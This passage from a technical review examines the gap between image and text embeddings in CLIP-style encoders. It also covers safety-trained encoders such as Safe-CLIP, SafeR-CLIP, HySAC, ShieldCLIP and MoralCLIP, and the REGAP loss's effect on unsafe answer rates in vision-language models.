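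The result is a constant gap between image and text embeddings, perpendicular to the directions that encode content. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues assumed this arrangement when they proved that the gap would not affect a simple classifier. There is now a reason to expect the arrangement in encoders.

The theorems are compatible, because one set describes the lowest loss and the other describes how training proceeds, but the claims about the cause conflict. In simulations by Chowers and colleagues, a gap remained even when the points began equally spread in all directions, so the gap doesn't require dimension collapse at the start. Yi and colleagues also assume the collapse without explaining where it comes from.

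A second conflict is harder to resolve. A gap survives in the simulations by Chowers and colleagues even though every point has a perfect match, but Schrodi and colleagues found that training closes the gap when captions are complete. One difference is that the simulations moved a few points directly, while the experiment trained whole networks, which may move embeddings in ways the simulations don't capture. Nobody has run the simulations and the experiment under the same conditions.

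### What happens when researchers close the gap

The simplest repair leaves the encoder unchanged, moves every image embedding part of the way along Δ towards the text, moves the text embeddings the other way, and rescales everything to length 1. Another repair deletes the dimensions that differ most between the modalities. Schrodi and colleagues found that most dimensions have similar averages for images and text but a few differ by a lot, and that two dimensions were enough to separate the modalities perfectly.

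Yi and colleagues compared both repairs with one of their own, which keeps only the directions that images and text share. They measured the gap as the angle between the two averages and tested how often CLIP chose the right label for a picture:

| Repair | CIFAR-10: angle | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ImageNet: angle | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7° | 89.0% | 71.0° | 63.3% |
| Shift the averages | 7.0° | 81.0% | 51.7° | 60.4% |
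| Delete dimensions | 72.5° | 14.9% | 69.7° | 49.5% |
| Keep shared directions | 5.4° | 86.4% | 50.4° | 62.5% |

CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so an accuracy of 14.9% is barely better than guessing. Deleting dimensions also hardly narrowed the gap between image and text embeddings here. Schrodi and colleagues closed the gap by deleting more and more dimensions, but accuracy fell sharply and then only partly recovered.

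An example from the paper shows why deleting a large coordinate does so much damage. An image has the embedding (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3), its own caption has (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02), and a wrong caption has (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45). The image's cosine similarity is 0.995 with the right caption and 0.975 with the wrong one. Deleting the first coordinate changes these to 0.82 and 0.92, so the wrong caption now scores higher. The first coordinate accounted for most of the length of all three vectors, so deleting it changes every comparison.

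Shifting does less harm, but it can also change which caption is nearest, because the rescaling step turns different embeddings by different angles and the gap in a real encoder isn't exactly at right angles to the content. The two modalities also arrange their contents differently. Schrodi and colleagues ranked the neighbours of each object class, once among image embeddings and once among text embeddings. In most of their tests, the two rankings agreed about as much as random orderings would. An encoder can still classify well, since it only needs the nearest label to be right, but no single shift can make two sets of embeddings coincide when they are arranged this differently.

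Chowers and colleagues avoid most of the damage by removing from Δ any component along the directions in which the texts vary. Moving all the texts along the rest of Δ changes their squared distances from a given image by the same amount, so the nearest text stays nearest. Accuracy on ordinary tests hardly changed.

### The gap has little effect on ordinary performance

If the gap did serious harm, encoders with smaller gaps should perform better. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 encoders and found a weak tendency for those with larger gaps to perform better. This could be because larger models tend to have larger gaps and also perform better. Among encoders trained on the same data, smaller gaps went with better performance in six or seven of ten comparisons, depending on how the researchers measured the gap, but most of these results weren't statistically significant. Chowers and colleagues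 sum up the research as showing at most a weak effect.

Retraining experiments also suggest that how the gap is closed matters more than how small it becomes. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on photographs and captions in several ways. The model trained in the usual way had a gap of 0.88, ranked the right caption first 75.8% of the time, and classified 51.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Raising the temperature to 0.7 cut the gap to 0.02, but the two scores fell to 49.7% and 15.5%. At a high temperature, the loss puts less weight on telling apart nearly identical items, which both tests require.

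They then replaced 1% of the wrong captions in the loss with wrong images, and 1% of the wrong images with wrong captions. Moving the modalities apart no longer makes every wrong answer less similar, so the loss now discourages it. This change cut the distance to 0.12 and kept the caption score at 75.8%, while ImageNet accuracy rose to 54.0%. Raising the share to 50% cut the distance further, to 0.05, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 46.3%. Fahim and colleagues likewise shrank the distance from 0.66 to 0.08 by adding terms to the loss, while the share of top-ranked captions that were correct fell only from 28% to 26%.

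Partly closing the gap between image and text embeddings sometimes helps a classifier that uses both. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, trained linear classifiers on paired image and text embeddings from four encoders, including embeddings of chest X-rays and their radiology reports. Narrowing the gap moderately improved the results, while closing it completely sometimes made them slightly worse.

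The researchers attribute the decline to a loss of information that only one modality carries, but there is another possible explanation. A linear classifier can normally cancel a constant shift by changing its threshold, so the shift itself removes no information. The changes must come from the rescaling, or from the shifted embeddings being easier or harder to train on. These results therefore don't show that the original gap kept any information from the classifier.

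### Where the gap does harm: small changes in wording

The gap most clearly reduces robustness, which Chowers and colleagues define as the chance that a little noise in the text embeddings leaves an image's nearest text unchanged. The boundary between two text labels is flat and lies halfway between them. Noise in the labels tilts this boundary, and the tilt moves it more at points farther from the labels. A tilt of 5 degrees moves the boundary by 0.07 at a distance of 0.8, but by less than 0.02 at a distance of 0.2. Noise is therefore more likely to change an image's nearest label when the gap is wide.

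Closing the gap between image and text embeddings provably increases robustness if the noise is random, averages to zero and is equally strong in all directions, and the gap is at right angles to the content. In experiments with several encoders, robustness rose steadily as the gap closed and fell as it widened, while accuracy without noise stayed the same. Closing the gap also helped when the embeddings were rounded to save storage.

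Rewording is the more practical test, since changing the template around a label can lower these models' accuracy by more than 6%. The researchers reworded the answers to multiple-choice questions about pictures, and accuracy improved once they closed the gap. Their theorem doesn't explain this improvement, because rewording violates its assumptions. Rewording moves text embeddings mostly along the directions in which texts already vary, and the movement doesn't average to zero.

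This problem could matter to anyone who screens pictures by comparing their embeddings with those of written labels. A borderline picture might pass under one phrasing of "harmful" and fail under another, though the study didn't test such labels. This instability is also a different problem from the judgment gap.

### A difference in averages is only part of the mismatch

Two sets of embeddings can have the same average and still not overlap. If the images lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the texts at (0, 1) and (0, −1), both averages are (0, 0) and the measured gap is zero, yet no image is near any text.

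In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in real encoders. They trained sparse autoencoders on a million embeddings from each of six encoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally each direction, or feature, stands for something recognisable, such as a colour or an action. They also added a mild penalty to the loss to encourage a picture and its caption to use the same features. On artificial data, this penalty didn't create shared features where there were none.

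Most features were active for both images and text. A few strong features were active for only one modality and acted much like a constant offset. Other single-modality features carried information, such as signs of bad cropping in images or patterns of names in text.

The researchers then compared two ways to reduce the mismatch. After they shifted the image and text averages together, captions still lay noticeably further from their nearest images than images lay from one another. When they instead removed all single-modality features, the two distributions nearly merged. So the mismatch includes both a difference in averages and variation found in only one modality.

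They report that removing these features doesn't harm retrieval, the ability to find the matching picture or caption. This holds for five of the six encoders, where their measure of lost recall was at most 0.021, but for the smaller of two CLIP models it was 0.125, which is not negligible. They also worked with the autoencoders' reconstructions, which captured 74% to 89% of the variation in the original embeddings, so some of the mismatch may lie in the part the autoencoders missed.

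This complicates the geometric hypothesis. Subtracting the averages would fully fix Rule B in the two-dimensional example, because the regions differ only by a shift. In a real encoder, a rule learned on text could also respond to features that vary only among images, and subtracting the averages would not fix the resulting errors.

### The closest these studies come to harm

None of these studies measures moral judgments or a judgment gap. The nearest evidence is a pair of tests in which Liang and colleagues varied the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Accuracy on a collection of hateful and harmless memes was highest with a wider gap, but it rose only from 58.0% to 58.1%.

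The other test used 10,954 photographs of faces and a list of labels that included animals and words such as "criminal". Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of faces given an offensive label in every racial group, for example from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces and from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces. A gap that was too narrow led to more crime-related labels and one that was too wide led to more animal labels, so narrowing the gap does not always make an encoder's labels less harmful.

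## Can an encoder be trained to mark harm the same way in both modalities?

Closing the gap between image and text embeddings moves harmful and harmless images alike, so it can't teach an encoder a moral distinction it lacks. Some researchers have instead retrained contrastive encoders on labelled examples of harm, so that the encoder either stops representing harmful content or represents it more clearly. These two aims conflict for a model that has to judge the images it is given.

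### Moving harmful content to safe regions

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) tried to remove harmful content from CLIP's embedding space. They built 165,000 training examples from ordinary photographs and captions. A language model rewrote each caption to include harmful content from one of 20 categories, such as hate, violence or theft, and an image generator made a picture from the new caption. Each example has a safe picture v, its caption t, and unsafe versions of both, v* and t*.

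The researchers kept a frozen copy of CLIP as a reference. If V and T are the image and text networks in training, and V₀ and T₀ are the frozen copies, the goal is

V(v*) ≈ V₀(v) and T(t*) ≈ T₀(t)

The new encoder should embed an unsafe picture where the original CLIP embedded its safe counterpart, and do the same for captions. A contrastive term also pulls each unsafe picture towards the safe caption and each unsafe caption towards the safe picture. Other terms keep safe pictures and captions near their original positions, so that models built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining.

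The researchers then mixed real images of nudity with 10,000 ordinary ones and searched the collection using unsafe captions. The top result was unsafe 57.1% of the time with CLIP and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP. Searches from unsafe pictures to text improved less, from 65.6% to 28.8%.

This apparent difference between modalities may come from the test. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, retrained Safe-CLIP, ran a similar search and found the opposite imbalance. Unsafe items made up 43.1% of the results for caption queries and 13.0% for picture queries. The original CLIP also did far worse in their search than in the earlier one, with over 99% unsafe results for caption queries, so the two searches were evidently not equally hard.

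Poppi and colleagues also put Safe-CLIP's image network into several versions of LLaVA. When LLaVA 1.5 (7B) described real images of nudity, the share of unsafe descriptions fell from 69.2% to 15.1%. Its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 50.4% on questions about diagrams and from 87.0% to 82.8% on questions about which objects a picture contains.

### Choosing better targets

Yousaf and colleagues found that Safe-CLIP had lost much more general ability than these LLaVA scores suggest. They measured zero-shot accuracy across 11 datasets, which is how often an encoder picks the right label for a picture without training on that task. CLIP averaged 74.3% and Safe-CLIP 52.2%.

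They attribute the problem to Safe-CLIP's fixed targets. For example, the training data pair an unsafe caption about a gun on a table next to a child with a safe caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. A caption about a child sitting at a table would fit better. If that caption happens to be in the same batch, Safe-CLIP's contrastive term uses it as a negative example and pushes the unsafe item away from it. Over many batches, this separates items that CLIP had correctly placed close together.

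SafeR-CLIP chooses a new target for each unsafe item before training. It uses the original text network to compare the unsafe caption with every safe caption and selects the most similar one, t̂. The picture belonging to t̂ becomes the target for the unsafe picture, so even picture targets are chosen by caption similarity alone.

The loss between modalities also changes. For an unsafe picture it is

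ℓ = log [1 + exp( cos(V(v*), T₀(t*)) − cos(V(v*), T₀(t̂)) )]

The loss pushes the picture away only from its own unsafe caption, as embedded by the original CLIP. If the picture has a similarity of 0.30 with the unsafe caption and 0.20 with the safe one, the loss is 0.74. Swapping the two similarities lowers it to 0.64. The formula includes no other safe captions, so the loss no longer penalises reasonable alternatives. A corresponding loss trains the text network, and a separate term pulls unsafe pictures towards safe pictures and unsafe captions towards safe captions.

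Yousaf and colleagues also built a test set of 1,000 examples whose safe and unsafe versions match more closely than those in the Safe-CLIP data. They trained all the fine-tuned encoders under the same settings:

| Measure | CLIP | Fine-tuned on safe data only | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy, 11 datasets | 74.3% | 67.3% | 52.2% | 60.2% |
| Unsafe caption retrieves its safe picture | 3.8% | 4.6% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
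| Unsafe picture retrieves its safe caption | 7.9% | 13.1% | 47.1% | 72.3% |
| Unsafe LLaVA descriptions, images of nudity | 75.5% | 66.8% | 31.5% | 25.4% |
| Unsafe LLaVA descriptions, broader set of harms | 24.2% | 17.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |

Fine-tuning on the safe examples alone lowered zero-shot accuracy by 7.0 points, so redirecting harm accounts for only part of the decline. Safe-CLIP lost another 15.1 points and SafeR-CLIP another 7.1. SafeR-CLIP's better targets and loss function roughly halved the drop from redirection, but its accuracy is still 14 points below the original CLIP's.

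The new loss helped captions more than pictures. On the Safe-CLIP test set, it raised the share of unsafe captions that retrieved their safe picture from 14.5% to 28.0%, while the share for unsafe pictures fell from 23.8% to 22.1%. Adding the new targets and a training schedule that starts with easy pairs brought the picture score to 24.6%, only slightly above Safe-CLIP's. Both scores rose substantially on the better-matched set, so poor pairing in the Safe-CLIP set may have hidden some of the improvement for pictures.

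The method also works with a newer VLM. In an extended version of the paper, the researchers applied it to SigLIP, another contrastive encoder, and used the modified encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Unsafe output on images of nudity fell from 19.6% to 9.4%, while scores on three general benchmarks fell by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

### Why removing harm could widen the judgment gap

A VLM that describes a harmful picture in harmless terms has not recognised the harm. Someone may want such descriptions from a captioning tool, but they would be a serious fault in a tool that screens posts.

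In the two-dimensional example, an ideal version of Safe-CLIP would move the harmful image from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, −0.8), where the benign image already is, and even Rule A would then classify it as benign. The harmful text would be unaffected because LLaVA's language model reads it without CLIP. The VLM would therefore still classify the harm as harmful when it appears in text, but as benign when it appears in an image. Real encoders redirect harm imperfectly, so some of the harm signal in images would survive, but the training tends to remove it.

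*SafetyPairs* (2025) offers indirect support for this concern. It tested LLaVA 1.5 as a safety classifier on pairs of similar images, one safe and one unsafe. LLaVA was more likely to make a mistake when CLIP's embeddings of the two images were more similar. Pairs that look alike may be hard for any judge, so the correlation doesn't prove that the embeddings caused the errors. The result is still relevant to Safe-CLIP, which deliberately makes the embeddings of safe and unsafe versions more alike.

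*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of removal and proposes keeping harmful content in its own region. Its encoder, HySAC, uses hyperbolic space, a curved space where the available room grows very quickly with distance from a central point. Training places safe captions nearest the centre, followed by safe pictures, unsafe captions and unsafe pictures. A user can move a query inwards to find a safe alternative or outwards to find the unsafe match. Given an unsafe caption, HySAC found the safe picture 30.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP. When asked for the unsafe picture, HySAC found it 81.1% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Safe-CLIP.

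HySAC can also classify a picture as unsafe if it lies more than a set distance from the centre. This gave 99.5% accuracy on a set of nude images, but that set contained no safe pictures, so a classifier that flagged every picture would have scored 100%. On a mixed set, HySAC missed 6.8% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones, the most false alarms of the six classifiers compared. The reported accuracy on the mixed set, 78.9%, is lower than those error rates allow, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

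HySAC marks harm in both modalities, but not in the same way, and this could contribute to false alarms. It uses distance from the centre to represent both harm and modality, so a safe picture starts out closer to the "unsafe" side than a safe caption does. In the two-dimensional example, a rule with a weight of +1 on modality similarly misclassifies a benign image as harmful.

### A picture and its caption can differ in harm

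Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and HySAC all learn from data that label a generated picture and its caption unsafe as a pair. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) labelled the two separately in a new set of 195,000 examples. Both were unsafe in 52.3% of the generated pairs and both were safe in 8.8%. In the remaining 39%, only one was unsafe, usually the caption. For example, a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, while a harmless caption about an operating room may produce a disturbing picture.

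ShieldCLIP uses these labels to move only unsafe items towards safe counterparts, leaving safe items where the original CLIP put them. If both items in a pair are unsafe, another term keeps them close to each other as they move. The researchers report that this reduced harmful output in search, image generation and LLaVA's descriptions more than earlier safety-trained encoders did.

The mixed pairs also matter for the judgment gap, because training a model to judge the fraud caption and the office picture the same way would introduce an error.

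### Arranging the space by moral category

*MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) is the most direct test of whether images and text can share a moral space. It uses Moral Foundations Theory, which comes from psychology and traces moral judgment to five kinds of intuition, each with a virtue and a vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, respect and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. An image can have several labels.

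To produce the labels, the researchers started with a database of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated. They removed ambiguous cases, trained a classifier on the rest, and used it to label pictures from two larger collections, for 15,000 in total. A captioning model then described each picture, and the researchers gave each caption its picture's labels without having anyone judge the caption separately.

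The added labels vary in quality. Condez and colleagues asked people to label 200 of the pictures, then compared the majority view with the classifier's labels on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier scored 0.45 on care but only 0.02 on respect for authority. Agreement among the people themselves, measured on a similar scale, was 0.42 on care and 0.22 on authority. The researchers conclude that the classifier captures genuine moral patterns, which is reasonable for care but hard to accept for authority.

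MoralCLIP combines CLIP's usual contrastive loss with a penalty based on these labels. If a picture has the set of labels A and a caption has the set B, their target similarity is

s = 2 · |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| − 1

The fraction is the number of labels the picture and caption share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. The target rescales this fraction to run from −1 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. A picture labelled "care" and "loyalty" and a caption labelled "care" and "respect" share one label out of three, so their target is −0.33. The penalty is the squared difference between this target and cos(x, y) / τ, where x and y are the two embeddings and the temperature τ is 0.07. It skips each picture's own caption and compares the picture only with other pictures' captions.

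The researchers tested retrieval with queries from the human-rated database, counting a result as relevant if it shared at least one moral label with the query. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant items come earlier in the ranking:

| Query and results | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | Fine-tuned without moral labels | MoralCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture to pictures | 42.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 71.7 |
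| Text to texts | 38.7 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 61.8 |
| Picture to texts | 39.8 | 40.5 | 41.5 | 64.4 |
| Text to pictures | 39.9 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 66.8 |

Training CLIP on the same pictures and captions without the moral labels made little difference, so the improvement comes from the labels. Safe-CLIP also scores close to CLIP, which suggests that moving harmful content away doesn't organise the remaining content by moral category. MoralCLIP's scores across modalities fall between its scores for pictures alone and text alone, so it seems to organise both modalities by much the same moral categories.

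However, Condez and colleagues also found that the embeddings separate only loosely into virtue, vice and neutral groups. On a scale of separation from −1 to 1, MoralCLIP scored 0.11 for pictures and 0.06 for text, compared with about 0.01 and 0 for CLIP. These results are less encouraging than the retrieval scores, because a verdict depends on telling virtue from vice.

### What the low similarity scores mean

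In the published retrieval examples, CLIP's cosine similarities between pictures and texts range from about 0.2 to over 0.5, while MoralCLIP's are below 0.1. Condez and colleagues suggest that this is because MoralCLIP gives more weight to abstract moral content than to a literal match, and because its text network learns from labels that people or the classifier gave to pictures.

A simpler explanation for the scores below 0.1 is that the penalty divides the cosine similarity by 0.07 before comparing it with the target. A picture and a caption with identical labels therefore meet their target of 1 when their cosine similarity is 0.07, and a pair with no shared labels meets its target at −0.07. Since the penalty trains the model toward such low scores, they don't show that MoralCLIP failed to connect the modalities.

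They do show that the connection is only relative, since a picture and a text with the same moral labels have a cosine similarity of 0.07, which puts them 86 degrees apart. Retrieval still works because it only compares the candidates with one another. A verdict usually depends on a threshold, so a constant offset can matter, as it did for Rule B. A stricter test would be to train a classifier on MoralCLIP's text embeddings and apply it unchanged to the image embeddings.

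The evidence is limited further because the captions inherit their labels from the pictures. If a caption leaves out the cruelty in a picture, it is still labeled "harm", and MoralCLIP gets credit for matching the two. The test measures agreement with judgments of the picture, so it doesn't show whether the encoder's output for text matches how people would judge that text. Human labels for the captions alone would help settle this, as ShieldCLIP's mixed pairs suggest.

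### From the encoder to a consistent verdict

Researchers can remove much of the unsafe content from an encoder's output, but doing so somewhat reduces its general ability. MoralCLIP shows that an encoder can also arrange pictures and text by shared moral categories, at least when captions are given their pictures' labels. Neither result establishes that a VLM using the encoder would judge the same content consistently.

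No published study appears to have put one of these encoders into a VLM and measured the gap between its judgments of pictures and its judgments of the same content in words. The LLaVA experiments with Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP counted unsafe descriptions of pictures but didn't test whether LLaVA judged the pictures acceptable. Qu and colleagues' test set could be used to measure the gap. If the argument about removal is right, replacing LLaVA-7B's image encoder with Safe-CLIP's should make the model judge even fewer of the pictures unacceptable and barely change its judgments of the text.

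Testing the encoders that organise harmful content would take more work. MoralCLIP's training loss has no term that keeps its embeddings near CLIP's original ones, so LLaVA's adapter would probably need retraining to work with them. Yousaf and colleagues consider hyperbolic encoders such as HySAC incompatible with current downstream uses. Even with a suitable adapter, the language model would have to connect the encoder's moral categories with what it learned about harm from text.

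## Does the gap survive the adapter, and does narrowing it there make models safer?

A VLM's language model receives the encoder's embeddings only after the adapter has transformed them. The gap in CLIP can therefore affect a VLM's verdicts only if a similar gap remains after the adapter. Measurements show that one does, and experiments with a training loss called REGAP have tested whether narrowing it there makes models safer.

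### How an adapter learns

In LLaVA-1.5, the model used in most of these experiments, CLIP's image network divides a picture into 576 patches and computes a vector for each. The adapter then converts each patch vector into one image token for the language model. It has two layers, whereas the first LLaVA's adapter was a single matrix.

In the first training stage, pretraining, developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the adapter on pictures with captions. The loss is

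L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, H)

H is the sequence of image tokens, and yₜ is the caption's t-th token. A correct next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the language model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Training calculates how small changes in H would alter the correct tokens' probabilities and adjusts the adapter to raise them.

The second stage, instruction tuning, uses questions and answers instead of captions. The loss has the same form, but now the language model's weights change too, and some developers also train the encoder. LoRA, a variant that uses fewer computing resources, trains a small set of added weights instead of the language model's own.

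Neither stage compares H with word embeddings. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the words in the caption or answer, so any vectors that make the language model likely to produce those words give a low loss, wherever they lie.

The loss also puts little pressure on the image tokens' length. In most current language models, each layer updates a hidden state h by the rule

h′ = h + F(Norm(h))

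Norm rescales h to a standard length before the layer applies its computation, F. Two tokens whose vectors point the same way therefore get the same update, even if one vector is 40 times as long as the other.

### Image tokens remain far from words

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared image tokens from three LLaVA models with the language models' word embeddings and found them nearly at right angles to each other. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that a typical image patch has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with even its closest word.

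Lengths differ as well. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the average length of image tokens after the adapter and of word embeddings in four VLMs:

| Model | Image tokens | Word embeddings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

An update of a given size turns a long token less than a short one. If a layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to a token, a word embedding of length 1.08 turns by 43 degrees, but an image token of length 40 turns by only 1.4 degrees. Li and colleagues found that image tokens do change direction more slowly than text tokens, especially in the models with the largest ratios of image to text token length. In Ovis 2.5, however, both change direction at about the same rate, even though its image tokens are 46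 times as long as its word embeddings.

Word embeddings may also be the wrong thing to compare image tokens with. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared image tokens with the hidden states of words in about three million captions, taken from several layers of the language model. In 15 VLMs, the nearest hidden states sensibly described the patch for 68% of image tokens, while the nearest word embeddings did so for 32%. Even image tokens that had just left the adapter tended to resemble text from the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16, so the adapter's output seems to be something like text that the language model has already partly processed.

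In three of the models, a few text vectors were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Krojer and colleagues removed this problem by centring and rescaling the image and text vectors separately, which also removes the difference between their averages. The image tokens therefore carried recognisable content that was obscured by a modality offset, as in the two-dimensional example.

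The offset shrinks inside the language model. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found that when image tokens are placed in the input, image and text hidden states occupy separate cones in the middle layers but merge by the final layers. The hidden states stay apart in designs that instead insert image features at many layers.

Early separation could still matter because it may affect how much the model uses the picture. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced image tokens with the most similar text tokens, and early layers gave those positions more weight. This suggests that the gap could make verdicts depend on the text without moving any picture towards the "safe" side.

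### Measuring the gap layer by layer

The distance between averages is a poor measure here, since it ignores spread and applies to only one layer. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate*, proposed a measure that covers both. At each layer k, they divide all the vectors by the average length of the text tokens and discard outliers. They then compute the Fréchet distance between image and text tokens:

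Dₖ = ‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr(Σᵥ + Σₜ − 2(ΣᵥΣₜ)^½)

μᵥ and μₜ are the averages of the image and text tokens. Σᵥ and Σₜ are their covariance matrices, which record how widely the tokens spread in each direction and which coordinates vary together. Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. The Modality Integration Rate (MIR) is the logarithm of the sum of Dₖ over all layers, so a lower MIR means a smaller gap.

The second term detects mismatches that don't show up in the averages. It is above zero in the earlier example, where the two images and two texts have the same average.

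However, the MIR has two limitations as a test of the geometric hypothesis. It hardly changed when Huang and colleagues paired pictures with unrelated news articles, so it measures whether images in general resemble text in general. A model could have a low MIR without placing a picture of harassment near a description of it. The MIR is also designed to keep the difference in vector length between image and text tokens, so a model can lower its score by shortening its image token vectors.

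### The correlation with unsafe answers

In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues asked whether VLMs with larger gaps are less safe. They measured the MIR of several open models and gave each one 750 harmful written requests, paired with related pictures from the web. They report the unsafe rate, the share of answers that a judge model labels harmful.

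The MIR correlated with the unsafe rate whether it was measured after pretraining (0.78) or after instruction tuning (0.71), and the two MIR measurements had a correlation of 0.93 with each other. The researchers conclude that the gap arises during pretraining, persists through instruction tuning and contributes to unsafe answers.

They calculated each MIR from only 100 image-text pairs. Huang and colleagues got 3.375 for LLaVA-1.5 from 100 samples and 3.376 from 1,000, so the small sample is probably not a major problem.

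The small number of models is a bigger problem. The paper lists MIR scores for six models, one of which the researchers trained with REGAP. Four of the others are LLaVA models that share two pretrained adapters, and the last, ShareGPT4V, has the same architecture. With six independent models, a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Neither correlation with the unsafe rate is that high, and these models are not independent. The link between the two gaps is stronger, although the six listed pairs of scores give a correlation of 0.90 rather than 0.93, or 0.86 without the REGAP model.

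Model size could also explain the pattern. Huang and colleagues found an MIR of 3.37 for LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 2.58 with a 13-billion-parameter one. If larger language models are also better at refusing harmful requests, MIR would correlate with safety even if the gap had no effect. Schrodi and colleagues faced the same confounder when they compared encoders.

### Adding the gap to the training loss

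The REGAP experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the gap and keeps the model and data fixed. The MIR is too slow and numerically unstable to use as a training loss, so Yang, Stice and colleagues used the average squared distance between a picture's m image tokens v and its caption's n text tokens t:

L_sim = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

The total pretraining loss is the caption loss plus α · L_sim. Because L_sim is much larger than the caption loss, the researchers set α to the ratio of the caption loss to L_sim during a warm-up period, then kept it fixed. For example, if the caption loss were 3 and L_sim were 1,600, α would be about 0.002.

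REGAP applies its loss at the language model's input layer because only the adapter is trained during pretraining. Narrowing the gap there also narrowed it in later layers. After instruction tuning, LLaVA-7B-LoRA had an MIR of 1.85 with REGAP and 3.81 without it.

The researchers then compared REGAP with MoCa, a method from Huang and colleagues that narrows the gap by learning to scale and shift the image tokens after each layer. The unsafe rates on seven tests were:

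| Test | Language model alone | LLaVA | LLaVA with REGAP | LLaVA with MoCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, generated picture | 26.1% | 68.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Harmful request, altered picture | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% | 59.1% |
| Harmful request, web picture | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
| Harm in the picture, first set | 2.6% | 31.4% | 29.8% | 31.2% |
| Harm in the picture, second set | 2.6% | 30.4% | 25.9% | 29.0% |
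| Harm in the picture, third set | 2.6% | 36.4% | 36.4% | 38.9% |
| Harm in the picture, fourth set | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 60.2% |
| Average | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% | 48.0% |

REGAP's largest gain, 16.3 percentage points, came on the same requests and web pictures that the researchers used for their correlations. MoCa did slightly better on that test but barely helped on the others.

REGAP lowered the unsafe rate by an average of 10.8 points when the written request was harmful, but by only 1.6 points when the harm was in the picture. The method mostly reduced how much an accompanying picture weakened the model's response to harmful words, which limits what it can do for the judgment gap.

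The other two VLMs improved more on average. ShareGPT4V's average unsafe rate fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and its largest drop on a single test was 24.6 points. MiniGPT-4's average fell from 54.4% to 30.1%, and its largest drop was 44.7 points. However, MiniGPT-4's result covers only the three tests with harmful requests, because it couldn't follow the instructions in the others. The researchers suspect that missing training data had impaired the model. They checked by hand that its answers were reasonable, but report general ability only for LLaVA.

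### What the added loss changes

Distance is probably not the main reason that pictures make LLaVA less safe, because REGAP removed most of it without restoring most of the safety. The reported MIR scores fit a base-10 logarithm, so a fall from 3.81 to 1.85 means that the summed distance shrank about 90-fold. On the three tests with harmful requests, however, REGAP closed only 28% of the difference between LLaVA and its language model alone. Part of that difference may come from instruction tuning, which can itself weaken refusals, so this comparison may be somewhat unfair to REGAP, but the effect is still modest for such a large change in distance.

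Much of the distance that REGAP removed probably came from a difference in vector length. Yang, Stice and colleagues found that LLaVA-7B's image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from one another. Li and colleagues measured lengths that nearly account for this. If all the vectors are at right angles to one another, an image token of length 39.96 is 40 away from a word embedding of length 1.08, while two such word embeddings are 1.53 apart, a ratio of 26. If the image tokens were as short as the word embeddings, the ratio would fall to 1 without any change in direction.

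The added loss, L_sim, also doesn't match parts of a picture to the right words, although the researchers describe it as fine-grained matching. Suppose a caption has two text tokens, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). An image token that matches the first has squared distances of 0 and 2, which average 1. An image token halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5), has an average squared distance of 0.5. L_sim is always lowest when every image token is at the average of the caption's tokens. Only the caption loss keeps the image tokens from collapsing to that point.

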